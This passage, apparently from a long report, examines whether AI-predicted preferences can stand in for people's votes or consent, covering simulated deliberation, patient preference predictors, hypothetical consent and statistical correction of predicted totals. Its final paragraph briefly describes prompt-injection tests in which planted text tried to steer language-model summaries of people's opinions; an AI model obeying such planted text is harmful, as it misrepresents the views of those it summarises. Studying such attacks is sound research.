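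When a survey forces people who can't decide to choose, they may answer at random or fall back on a simple rule, and the model will treat their answer as a preference. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people report that they can't decide. In their simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's priorities accurately. Real people, unlike simulated ones, might also use the option to avoid thinking.

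Some priorities concern a whole series of decisions. A rater may want every neighborhood to receive its fair share of donations over a month. Whether P should get today's milk then depends on where the other donations went, so the rater can't express this priority by comparing P and Q alone. Flanigan and Si show that when a priority depends strongly enough on other decisions, no number of isolated comparisons can reveal that a person has it. The food-rescue researchers partly avoided this problem by including the donations each recipient had recently received among their factors.

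### Four answers a model might predict

If people form some preferences while answering, designers have to decide which answer a model should predict. It could be the person's snap answer, their answer after thinking alone, their answer after hearing other people, or the answer they would give with much more knowledge and better judgment.

A rater's first reaction, view after reflection, view after discussion and fully informed view can produce different votes. Suppose a tobacco company offers to buy a food charity a refrigerated van, and raters A, B and C must vote on whether to accept. At first, A and B want the van and C dislikes the company. After a week, B begins to worry about what the company wants in return. At a meeting, a driver persuades C by describing how much food spoils every summer. With full information, A would also know that several regular donors will leave when they hear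 about the deal.

| Answer the model predicts | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap answer | Yes | Yes | No | Accept the van, 2 to 1 |
| After a week of thinking alone | Yes | No | No | Refuse, 2 to 1 |
| After the meeting | Yes | No | Yes | Accept, 2 to 1 |
| With full knowledge | No | No | Yes | Refuse, 2 to 1 |

Every prediction in the table could be correct, and someone who thinks accurate prediction is enough would still need another reason to choose which row should determine the vote.

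Designers often get snap answers because they are the easiest to collect. Boerstler's participants typically took 6 or 7 seconds over even the hard pairs. Quick answers may be fine for routine donations, but a charity that wants its members' considered opinion on tobacco money would need to train and test its models on answers people gave after thinking, because predicting quick answers more accurately wouldn't reveal that opinion.

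An answer given after discussion depends on who attends and what they say. B might vote against the van after one meeting and for it after another, so a model would have to predict what happens at the meeting as well as how B responds to it.

The best-known idealised target is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. He wanted an AI to act on people's extrapolated wishes where those wishes agree, which isn't exactly a vote. In the example, C still disagrees, so the proposal might give no clear instruction.

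Hoang's proposal for a "virtual democracy of our better selves' volitions" comes closer to voting. A volition is what a person would prefer to prefer. For example, someone may choose to watch a cat video but wish they preferred mathematics videos. Hoang expects that better-informed people would reject some of our present views, as people came to reject past attitudes to slavery. He also expects that our better selves would approve of some things we now find repellent, which makes the result hard to trust.

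### Simulated deliberation in South Korea

Leike's simulated panels would predict what people think after a discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea against South Korea's 2017 public deliberation on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it had studied the arguments, and after a three-day session.

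The researchers took 498 records from the first survey and used six language models to simulate the people in them. Each simulated participant, or agent, was based only on one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. As a comparison, the same agents wrote three rounds of arguments without seeing the other agents' arguments.

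The table gives the percentage in favor of resuming construction, among those who took a side:

| Stage | Real panel | GPT-6-luna | Qwen-3.8-flash | Range of all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0 | 69.5 | 89.0 | 29 to 89 |
| After information | 59.3 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 34 to 63 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 31 to 49 |
| After writing alone instead | (none) | 47.6 | 48.6 | 28 to 49 |

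Information made the real panel slightly more favorable to the reactors, but it made the agents less favorable in five of the six models. Discussion hardly changed the panel's overall position, while the simulated debates changed the agents' position by up to 18 points. All six models ended with a majority for stopping construction, so a government that relied on any of them would have got the opposite of the panel's recommendation. Yet when the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction.

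Debating also had surprisingly little effect on the agents. Those who wrote alone ended within 9 points of those who had a discussion. In another test, Jang and colleagues gave agents an argument against their current position and varied who had supposedly made it. When the argument was attributed to the agent itself, 81% to 93% switched sides. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. A transcript in which agents answer one another politely and change their minds may therefore look like deliberation even if they would have changed their minds anyway.

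The agents had far less personal data than a good digital twin would have, which may explain why so many of their initial answers were wrong. Telling each agent how the real person had first answered brought the final results closer to the panel's, though mostly because agents kept the position they had been given. The real session also included experts, moderators and time for questions, which a few short summaries can't replace.

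The study can't show how well the models predicted individual changes of mind, because the organizers didn't release each person's later answers. The panel's figure held steady at 59%, but many people could have switched in opposite directions. Anyone who wants individual models to predict opinions after discussion will need real people's individual answers from after a discussion.

### Predicting a decision that nobody has made

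A defender of predicted votes can reply that people's answers may be predictable even if they construct them on the spot. The casino experiment supports this, since Lichtenstein and Slovic designed the bets expecting people to choose one and put a higher price on the other. If a model's input had included whether a player was about to choose or to name a price, it could have predicted both well. People's answers to the easy kidney questions were almost perfectly stable, and even their wavering on the hard ones was partly predictable from their weights. A system could use this to identify close calls and send them back to the raters.

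This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that constructed preferences make prediction impossible, but it doesn't settle which prediction to count when different ways of asking lead to different answers. The defender could fix the method in advance, for example by having the models predict how each rater would choose between P and Q after five minutes' thought. There will then usually be a fact to predict, but somebody has to justify the five minutes and the wording of the question. Live votes have the same difficulty, since somebody has to write the ballot. But live voters can complain that a question is misleading or ask for more time, while a model only predicts the answer to the question as worded.

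Predicting how someone will make up their mind is also different from making it up for them. The worker whose employer expected him to resign on Friday hadn't resigned yet, but he may already have wanted to leave. If a rater's preference is constructed only when the question is put, the rater may not yet have an opinion, let alone have voted.

If rater B has long believed that short drives matter most, a model that votes for the closer recipient relies on an opinion B already has. But if B has never thought about tobacco money, the model relies on an opinion B would have formed. The charity can truthfully say that B would probably have refused the van, but not that B opposes accepting it, because B hasn't weighed the spoiled food against the company's motives.

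For most donations this hardly matters. Nobody needs to form an opinion about the hundredth delivery of bread, and the system is meant to spare people that work. But Keswani's participants seemed to learn from one choice to the next, and some members would probably learn from deciding about the van. After thinking about tobacco money, B might answer differently when a brewery or a casino offers help. If the models handle all three offers, B will be no better prepared to judge the next one, and a new model fitted to B's answers won't reflect what B could have learned.

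## Whether a correct prediction carries the person's consent

If a correct prediction can ever replace consent, the most likely place is a hospital. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that roughly a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't make important decisions for themselves when they come up. Some are unconscious, and others are delirious or have had a stroke. Somebody else has to decide whether to operate or to switch off a ventilator, and can't avoid the decision by doing nothing.

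### Deciding as the patient would have decided

Medical ethics has a widely accepted order of rules for these cases. The first is to follow any instructions the patient has left. People can leave instructions in an advance directive, a document where they list the treatments they would want or name someone to decide for them. Most people never write one, and many directives are too vague for the case at hand.

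The next rule is substituted judgment. When a patient cannot decide, a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do this, the surrogate and the doctors choose whatever would benefit the patient most.

Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide substituted judgment into a factual question (what the patient would have decided) and a moral claim (that others ought to act on that decision). A better predictor helps answer only the factual question. The usual defence of the moral claim is that it respects the control patients had over their lives while they could exercise it.

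Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and surrogates separately guessed their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin. Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which it did.

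Even these figures may flatter the relatives. Another study called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about imagined strokes. The surrogates matched 76.5% of the answers, but anyone who gave every patient the most common answer would have done better in all four scenarios:

| Choice for the patient | Surrogates' accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
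|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or a trial with an adaptive design | 49% | 58% |

### From a survey to a model of one patient

If the most common answer does this well, a hospital might not need to ask the relatives. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a simple rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. On the scenarios it could handle, which were fairly easy, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

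But the two methods make different mistakes. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose the other 25% would want it, and 1,000 people fall into such a coma. The rule gets 750 of them right and lets the other 250 die against their wishes. Relatives who are right 68% of the time about both groups get only 680 right, but these include 170 of the 250 who wanted to be kept alive. Someone who holds the minority view would therefore be much safer with a relative, even though the rule makes fewer mistakes overall.

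In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version called the Patient Preference Predictor. A large survey would ask people about themselves, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate what that patient would prefer. Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the estimate. It could inform the discussion, settle the matter unless a surrogate objected, or settle the matter unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

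*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing the survey with a model of the individual patient. Developers would fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on texts that could include the patient's emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what the patient would want.

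In one example, S, a 26-year-old woman, is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey-based predictor might find that most young women like S would refuse it, while a model trained on her own writing might show that she would probably accept it.

An earlier proposal, *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020), describes learning a utility function for each patient, much as the food charity does for each rater. It warns that in the worst case the program might make decisions "that the patient never considered".

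### Right for somebody else's reasons

Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin objected to the survey-based predictor on the grounds that respecting patients requires more than correctly predicting their choices. On a strong version of this view, a surrogate should use only reasons the patient would have used. Suppose a man would refuse dialysis because he watched his mother go through it, and a model correctly predicts his refusal from his age and postcode. Following the prediction would give him the care he wanted, but partly on the basis of his postcode, which was not one of his reasons.

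Using the patient's own data should help with this. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox doubted it would help enough, because a language model can't understand a patient's reasons and may default to the most common view in its training data.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, respond that relatives often don't know the patient's reasons either. Knowing that a patient doesn't want treatment in a coma is helpful even if nobody knows why. They add that a model can offer reasons for people to check. For instance, it might cite an email in which the patient, writing about a friend's father who couldn't communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to live like that.

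The reply about Grandpa is convincing if he told someone what he wanted. If a model inferred his wishes from other things he wrote, the reasons matter more, because they help us judge whether the inference applies to his present situation. John's email is good evidence of what he would want if he had permanently lost his speech, but much weaker evidence if he has a fair chance of talking again within a year. His family could only see that difference by reading the email.

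### Unhelpful or unnecessary

That suggests giving the family the email and leaving out the prediction. Marchegiani (2026) argues for this in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If a patient's writings contain clear evidence about the decision, people can look at it directly. Fine-tuning makes that evidence less useful because it removes the date, the recipient and any sign that the patient was joking.

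If the writings contain no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer, perhaps in the patient's own style, based on patterns in other people's data. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned to associate refusing life support with ordering Chinese food while watching horror films. The family might easily mistake the model's answer for the patient's own view.

Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool that finds relevant passages in the patient's writings and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would interpret them.

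The argument leaves out cases between these two extremes. A patient may have made fifty remarks about independence, religion and hospitals. Most of them point the same way, though none settles the question. A model might weigh them better than an exhausted relative could. Indirect evidence like this helped Park's digital twins but hardly helped Peng's, whose questions were further from that evidence. The people at S's bedside could not tell from a model's fluent answer which kind of case hers was.

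Earp and colleagues had already answered a similar worry from Starke and Jox by saying that developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects the patient's own data, and that only experiments will show how well this works. That's fair, but S's family couldn't learn from an experiment on average accuracy whether her particular answer was a guess.

A search tool could help with predicted votes too. Before the food charity counts B's predicted vote on the tobacco company's van, it could search B's answers for anything relevant. If it finds nothing, the members will know that the vote is mostly a guess about people like B.

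### Patients who don't want to be predicted

Some patients care about who makes a decision as well as what the decision is. A woman might want her husband to choose for her even if he is likely to get it wrong. Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper credits this objection to Mainz and calls such wishes process preferences.

Most people seem to favor using a predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part in the decision and 15.2% would not. A hospital that used one for every incapacitated patient would therefore follow the wishes of most of them but go against those of about one in seven, who would be unable to object.

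In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using such predictors. A common view among those interviewed was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

Earp and colleagues say patients should ideally give permission in advance. If a patient hasn't, a surrogate could consent to the use of personal data, or the model could use only public material. Families could also ignore the prediction.

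The 2024 proposal also suggests that the model could predict process preferences. This may help us learn how much S would have wanted her parents involved. It can't establish that she would have let a model speak for her, because anyone who doubts the model's authority over the feeding tube has the same reason to doubt its authority over that question. The same problem arises when an individual model predicts that its rater would have authorised it.

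### Why an instruction outranks a prediction

Suppose a woman has refused a ventilator in her advance directive, but a model that is right 95% of the time predicts that she would accept one. Most people would still follow the directive, even though a sufficiently accurate prediction should be able to outweigh it if the directive is only evidence of what she would want.

Funer and Hempeler explain why by quoting the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". The woman was making a decision when she wrote hers. Funer and Hempeler note that supporters of the predictors also rank explicit instructions above predictions. The fact that instructions are usually better evidence wouldn't explain ranking them first when the predictor is more reliable. The ranking makes more sense if patients have a right to decide in advance, as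 well as an interest in getting what they want.

A predictor may even have to depart from the choice a patient would have made. Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that it should aim at patients' deeper values. If a patient had always refused intravenous drugs because she feared needles, Earp and colleagues wouldn't want doctors to withhold those drugs now. Treating her may be kind and sensible, but the doctors can't say that she would have consented, because they know she would have refused and are treating her for a different reason.

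### What researchers have tested

Nobody has yet tested a predictor against the real treatment choices of patients who had lost capacity. The closest study is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and others, who had criticised the idea before building this prototype. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the people's partners. Like the studies of surrogates, this study compares predictions with what people say about an imagined emergency.

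Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, report that no hospital had adopted a patient preference predictor in the 18 years since researchers first proposed one. They blame the design, which treats a few general preferences as if they applied in every clinical setting. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they hadn't finished a detailed prototype of their language-model version.

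They hope such a model could reach about 85% accuracy, because Park's earlier twins scored roughly that in predicting survey answers. But those twins matched only about 68% of people's answers, which was about 85% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when retested.

A proper test would be difficult because if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether that was the right choice. A patient who recovers can answer, but the illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity, by comparing a prediction from older data with what they say shortly before they lose capacity and, if possible, after they recover.

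Training a model of someone can change what that person wants. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people used five rounds of imagined scenarios to train an AI agent to make care decisions for them. Nine changed at least one stated preference during the training. One person sharply lowered their settings for pain and cost after the fourth scenario. An agent trained on that person's first answers would have used preferences the person changed later in the same session.

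### How a voter differs from a patient

The medical case for prediction depends on nobody being able to ask the patient. If S woke up, her doctors would have to ask her about the feeding tube, however good their model was. Most raters are conscious and reachable by email. A charity that counts B's predicted vote instead of contacting B may save B some trouble, but it can't claim that it had no alternative.

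A group can also manage without a missing vote, but a doctor needs a decision about S, because she will die without food. If C misses the meeting about the van, A and B can still vote, postpone the decision or follow the charity's rule for ties. Recording C as absent gives C less influence, but it is accurate, and people who set up voting rules expect some members to be absent.

Medical decisions also mainly affect the patient, though they can be terrible for the family. Earp and colleagues point out that most patients care about that effect on their family. If a model wrongly predicts that S would refuse tube feeding, S dies. But if C's model wrongly predicts a vote against the van and breaks a tie between A and B, the people who lose the van include A and everyone the charity feeds. They have a claim to a say in whether C's model counts. C can't accept the risk of an error on their behalf,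 even if C would gladly have accepted it.

An operation is usually permissible because the patient consented to it, but the result of a vote doesn't need each person's consent, since the losers have to accept a result they voted against. A rater would still need to consent to having a model vote for them, and a correct prediction of their view on milk or vans doesn't show that they would agree to this.

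A relative usually makes choices for one patient, can ask the doctors questions, and has to live with the outcome. A predictor could make the same kind of mistake in every hospital that uses it. If it underestimated refusals, as several digital twins did with the risky vaccine, it would often predict that patients would agree to treatments they would have refused. Relatives also make mistakes, but different families are less likely to make the same one.

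The comparison favours predicted votes in some respects. A wrong vote may not change the result, whereas a wrong prediction about S can't be offset by a correct one about somebody else. The stakes of a vote are usually lower too, so someone who would never let a model decide whether she lives might be happy for it to help choose where to send the bread.

### What hypothetical consent can do

Suppose none of these differences mattered, and the charity knew for certain that B would have agreed, if asked, to let a model vote. This would be hypothetical consent. In his 1973 article "The Original Position", the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. He was discussing John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

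In one of Dworkin's examples, a man owns a painting and doesn't know what it is worth. On Monday he would have sold it for $100 if anyone had asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be absurd for a buyer to demand the painting for $100 on Wednesday, even though the buyer is right about what would have happened on Monday, because the owner never agreed to sell it.

The same goes for B. Even if the charity could prove that B would have accepted the model last month, B could still refuse today without breaking a promise.

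But imagined agreement can still show that an action is reasonable. In Dworkin's own example, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing from the deck. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other expects to win and refuses. It's natural to tell him that he would have agreed to abandon the hand if they had discussed it before the game. This means that the solution is plainly fair and he objects only because he has good cards, not that he made a promise.

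In a 2017 article, the philosopher David Enoch separates two things that people value about autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's life, and non-alienation is living in line with one's deepest commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can't give people the final say but can help protect those commitments.

This fits the medical cases well. An unconscious Jehovah's Witness can't refuse a blood transfusion, but giving one would still violate a belief that has shaped the patient's life, and a good prediction could prevent this. It fits most votes less well, since few people have deep commitments about where a food charity sends its milk, and a vote is valuable largely because it gives them a share in the final decision.

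Even a correct prediction can be far from consent, as a case that Wilkinson and colleagues discuss shows. Hannah Jones, a seriously ill British girl, refused a heart transplant in a case that made the news in 2008. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad. If a perfect model had predicted all this while she was still refusing, Wilkinson and colleagues would count the prediction as a reason to operate, though not necessarily a decisive one. But the surgeons couldn't have said she had consented. They would have had to justify operating on a child against her wishes by arguing that it would save her life and that she would later approve.

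Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictions to help decide what is in a patient's best interests. This avoids the problem, since a doctor who says a treatment will probably suit a patient isn't claiming that the patient chose it. Similarly, a charity could send the milk to Q because Q is close and most members would probably approve, without recording anybody's vote.

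### Which raters the medical argument could cover

The medical argument applies most naturally to people who can't be asked, about matters that are mainly their own. A housing cooperative might have to decide whether to keep or give up the flat of a member in a coma. If she left no instructions, her family and neighbours have good reason to consider what she would want, and a model of her might help. The case for using her predicted vote on repainting the stairs is weaker, because the other members can decide that without her.

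The argument applies only partly to dead raters. If rater A leaves the charity some money and dies, the charity should care what A would have wanted done with it, and A's model may be better evidence of that than the treasurer's memory. But only the living members have to live with the charity's other decisions. Counting dead members' models would also give the dead a growing share of the vote. If the charity always had 100 living members and five died each year, the dead would outnumber the living after 21 years.

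People who are temporarily out of reach have a better claim, because the result will affect them when they return. Usually the group can wait for them, or they can appoint a proxy before they leave. The argument is stronger if a whole section of the group is missing for the same reason. Suppose a flood cuts off one village while the surrounding district votes on how to share emergency supplies. Treating the villagers as absent would leave the decision to people competing with them for the supplies. A prediction of what the villagers want would be much better than nothing, and Dworkin's poker players show why the rest of the district should take it seriously. But the villagers still wouldn't have voted, and they should be able to reopen the decision once the roads are clear.

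Raters who have no time to answer, as when a self-driving car is about to crash, are more like unconscious patients in an ambulance. But the carmaker has years to ask people about crashes in general, and in medicine an instruction given in advance takes priority over a prediction. A company that could have asked and didn't is responsible for the shortage of time. The medical argument supports predicting people's answers only in emergencies the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen, when the car has to do something and a good guess about what people would accept is better than an arbitrary choice.

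The medical argument doesn't cover the largest group, the raters who could answer but haven't been asked or have ignored the question. If a patient is awake and hasn't replied, her doctor asks again, and if she says she doesn't want to discuss it, the doctor can't take a model's answer as her consent.

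## Checking predicted votes by asking some of the people

A group that can't ask all its members about a question can usually ask a few hundred of them. It can then compare their answers with the predicted votes and use the differences to correct the total. Without this correction, the total can be a poor guide. In their 19 studies, Peng and colleagues found that the digital twins' average answer missed the real average by 0.35 standard deviations, making it about as informative as asking ten people at random.

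### Correcting the total

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. For a simple average, such as the share of raters who vote yes, their method is the same as one that survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, it is

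corrected share = (average predicted vote of all raters) + (average of actual minus predicted vote among the raters asked)

Suppose the food charity now has 10,000 raters and must decide whether to accept the tobacco company's van. The models predict that 52% will say yes. The charity picks 400 raters at random and asks them. The models had predicted 52.5% support among these 400, but only 46.5% say yes. The predictions were 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 52 − 6 = 46%, which changes the result from a narrow yes to a no.

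The answers of the 400 might look like this:

| | Said yes | Said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted yes | 178 | 32 | 210 |
| Predicted no | 8 | 182 | 190 |
| Total | 186 | 214 | 400 |

The models were right about 360 of the 400 people, or 90%, but most of their mistakes favored the van. Adding more models would not have removed this shared error.

The correction works even if the models are badly biased. If they had all been more biased towards yes, the predicted share would have risen by about the same amount among the 400 as among the 10,000, and the two changes would have canceled. But the 400 must be a random sample, and their answers to this question must not be used to train the models beforehand. Otherwise the predictions will be more accurate for the 400 than for everyone else.

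A charity with few live answers must therefore choose between improving the models and checking them. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that correcting simulated responses with even a small number of human answers can reduce their bias. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) describe a way to do some of both by dividing the respondents into groups and predicting each group's answers with a model trained only on the other groups.

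People who don't reply are a more serious problem. Suppose the charity had to invite 1,000 raters to get its 400 answers, and 56% of the 600 who ignored the invitation would have said yes. Support among all 1,000 would then be about 52%, and the correction would have made a correct result wrong. Wei and Zhu warn that the method doesn't fix this kind of bias. Repeated checks could make it worse. *Aplaud* (2026), a paper on predicting individuals' survey answers, lists fatigue, dropout and rising payments among the obstacles to surveying the same people again.

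### When the models beat a plain poll

The charity could also ignore the models and report that 46.5% of its sample said yes. Whether the models improve on this estimate depends on how often their predictions are right.

The uncertainty of a plain poll depends on how much the votes vary, while the uncertainty of the corrected estimate depends on how much the models' errors vary. On a question that splits people evenly, the variance of a yes-or-no vote is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each model error is +1, −1 or 0, so if the models are wrong about a share e of the raters and the errors in the two directions nearly balance, the variance is about e. The corrected estimate is therefore more precise than the poll only if e is below about 0.25, that is, if the models are right more than about 75% of the time. At 90% accuracy, e is 0.10, and the 400 answers give about the same precision as a plain poll of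 400 × 0.25 / 0.10 = 1,000 people.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(variance / 400). For the vote on the van, it depends on accuracy as follows:

| Models' accuracy among the 400 | Margin of error, basic method | Equivalent plain poll, basic method | Equivalent plain poll, tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.3 points | 340 people | 480 people |
| 75% | 4.9 points | 400 people | 540 people |
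| 80% | 4.3 points | 510 people | 630 people |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 1,030 people | 1,140 people |

A plain poll of the 400 has a margin of error of 4.9 points, so support for the van could be anywhere from about 42% to 51%, which includes a possible majority. With models that are 90% accurate, the corrected estimate narrows that range to between 43% and 49%, which rules out a majority.

The last column uses a later version of the method, which Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. It starts from the poll and adjusts it by a fraction λ (lambda) of what the models suggest:

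poll result − λ × (predicted share among those asked − predicted share among everyone)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 gives the plain poll. Choosing λ by how closely the predictions match the answers gives poor models little weight, so the result should be at least as precise as the poll if the sample is large enough to choose λ well.

### How much models have saved in practice

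When the predictions are good, the method can require far fewer human labels. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed people to label 189 images instead of 449. In all their applications, the range calculated from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

People's opinions are harder to predict than the shapes of galaxies. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 survey outcomes, predicting them only from facts such as age, education and income. When they estimated averages, models trained on earlier survey answers made the samples as informative as samples 7% to 12% larger, on average. The gain was about 3% with the best language models. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combination was no more informative than 11,275 human decisions alone.

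Individual models trained on a rater's own answers could do better, depending on the question. With the tuned method, the equivalent poll size is about n / (1 − r²), where n is the number of people asked and r is the correlation between predicted and actual answers. Peng's twins had an average correlation of 0.20 on new subjects, which would make 400 answers equivalent to about 417. The 0.64 that Park and colleagues estimated for more familiar survey questions would make them equivalent to nearly 680. These are upper limits, because the charity must estimate how well the models predict from the same small sample. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) distinguishes this theoretical limit from the reduction in human answers that researchers can achieve in practice.

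Very small samples may gain more. In the Brazilian policy experiment, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* took the choices of 5% of the participants, about 13 people, and added a language model's predictions for some of the others. This raised the share of the variation in the proposals' popularity that the data could explain from about 30% to about 75%. With a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. But the researchers added these predictions without the correction, so any bias in the model could have carried over into the result.

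Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough answers to measure a model's bias would be satisfied with those answers alone. Often they would be. If only 30% of the 400 raters had wanted the van, nobody would have needed a model to predict the result. And if another 600 raters would answer an email, the charity could get the same precision by asking them. The models are most useful when answers are expensive to collect and the result is close.

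### Deciding which questions to return

Checking every decision with 400 people would be a lot of work. If the charity places 100 donations a day, each of its 10,000 raters would have to answer four questions a day. The charity therefore needs rules for deciding which questions to return to the raters, for a check or a full vote.

One rule is to return questions to people when the models' predictions are uncertain, for example when many of them are near 50%. This would catch close calls like the hard kidney choices, but it fails when a model gives a high probability to the wrong vote. Suppose rater B answers very consistently and has weights of (4, 8) on need and nearness. B's model gives Q a utility of 8.4 and P a utility of 5.2, so it predicts a vote for Q with 99.9% probability. After Q's refrigerator breaks, the model still gives a 99.9% probability that B would send Q the milk. Michael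 Jordan, one of the inventors of prediction-powered inference, told Lab Manager that general models can answer many questions, but "we don't know which questions they answer well".

The charity could also return any case with a feature that was absent from the training data. A program can easily check this when each case is a list of numbers, but only for features that somebody has recorded. If the form has no box for refrigerators, the check will find nothing unusual. Language models can process a description of the breakdown, but someone has to decide how different a case must be to count as new. Every case differs from the old ones in some way, so a strict rule would return nearly all of them. Asking the person who enters the donation whether the form leaves out anything important may work better.

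Another rule compares the predicted margin with the size of past errors. If predicted totals have typically missed by 4 points, a predicted 52% is too close to call, and the charity should ask the raters. This is sensible for familiar questions, but errors measured on questions about milk and bread may be a poor guide to errors on a question about tobacco money. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, an error of 0.35 standard deviations, the average in Peng's studies, would be about 18 points, so even a predicted 65% could be on the wrong side.

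Hullman and colleagues explain that good results on old questions don't justify trusting a model on new ones, since the old ones may have been in its training data. In a review they cite, only one of 53 studies comparing people with language models tested the models' predictions on novel scenarios.

The remaining rule is to return high-stakes questions to the people, however confident the models are. This protects against confident mistakes if somebody recognizes the stakes. A rule applied to each bread delivery separately would never return any of them, because a single delivery matters little, even though it matters a lot if deliveries pass over the same neighborhood for a year.

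The stakes also affect how much support a proposal should need. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line*, note that some decisions may call for approval from 90% of people, while 40% may be enough for others. They add that a total can't show whether the objections are scattered or come from one close-knit minority. If 98% of raters approve of closing a depot, the other 2% may all live in the valley that depends on it. A random sample of 400 would include only about eight of them, too few to measure their opinion to within 30 points, so the charity should ask everyone in the valley.

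### Catching confident mistakes

Suppose the models confidently predict 70% support for a proposal, their totals have never been off by more than 5 points, and nobody thinks the stakes are high. If actual support is 45%, none of the rules would send the question back to the people unless somebody noticed something unfamiliar about it.

If the charity asks 50 random raters and holds a full vote whenever 28 or fewer say yes, it will catch this mistake about 95% of the time. If the 70% is correct, it will hold an unnecessary vote only 2% or 3% of the time. Such a small sample won't detect an error of a few points, but such an error can change only close results, which the margin rule should return anyway. The charity should choose the cutoff before it sees any answers, since otherwise it could stop asking as soon as it likes the result.

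Wei and Zhu suggest something similar for surveys. Interviewers can use early interviews to find which results are already precise enough, then spend their remaining time on the questions and groups that the models predict poorly.

A more cautious system would send every question to people until the models had predicted human answers well enough on questions of that kind. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a gate that allows researchers to use a model's estimates only after they pass several tests against human answers. The gate doesn't cover safety-critical claims unless people have validated them independently. The charity might struggle to decide which questions are of the same kind. If someone filed the tobacco van under "donated equipment", where the models had an excellent record, the system might let the models answer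 without asking people.

### Tampering with the text

Prompt injection (planting text that steers a model) could also change the predictions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested it on a related task, in which language models summarized small groups of British people's opinions on policy questions. The researchers replaced one person's opinion in each group with text meant to steer the summary.

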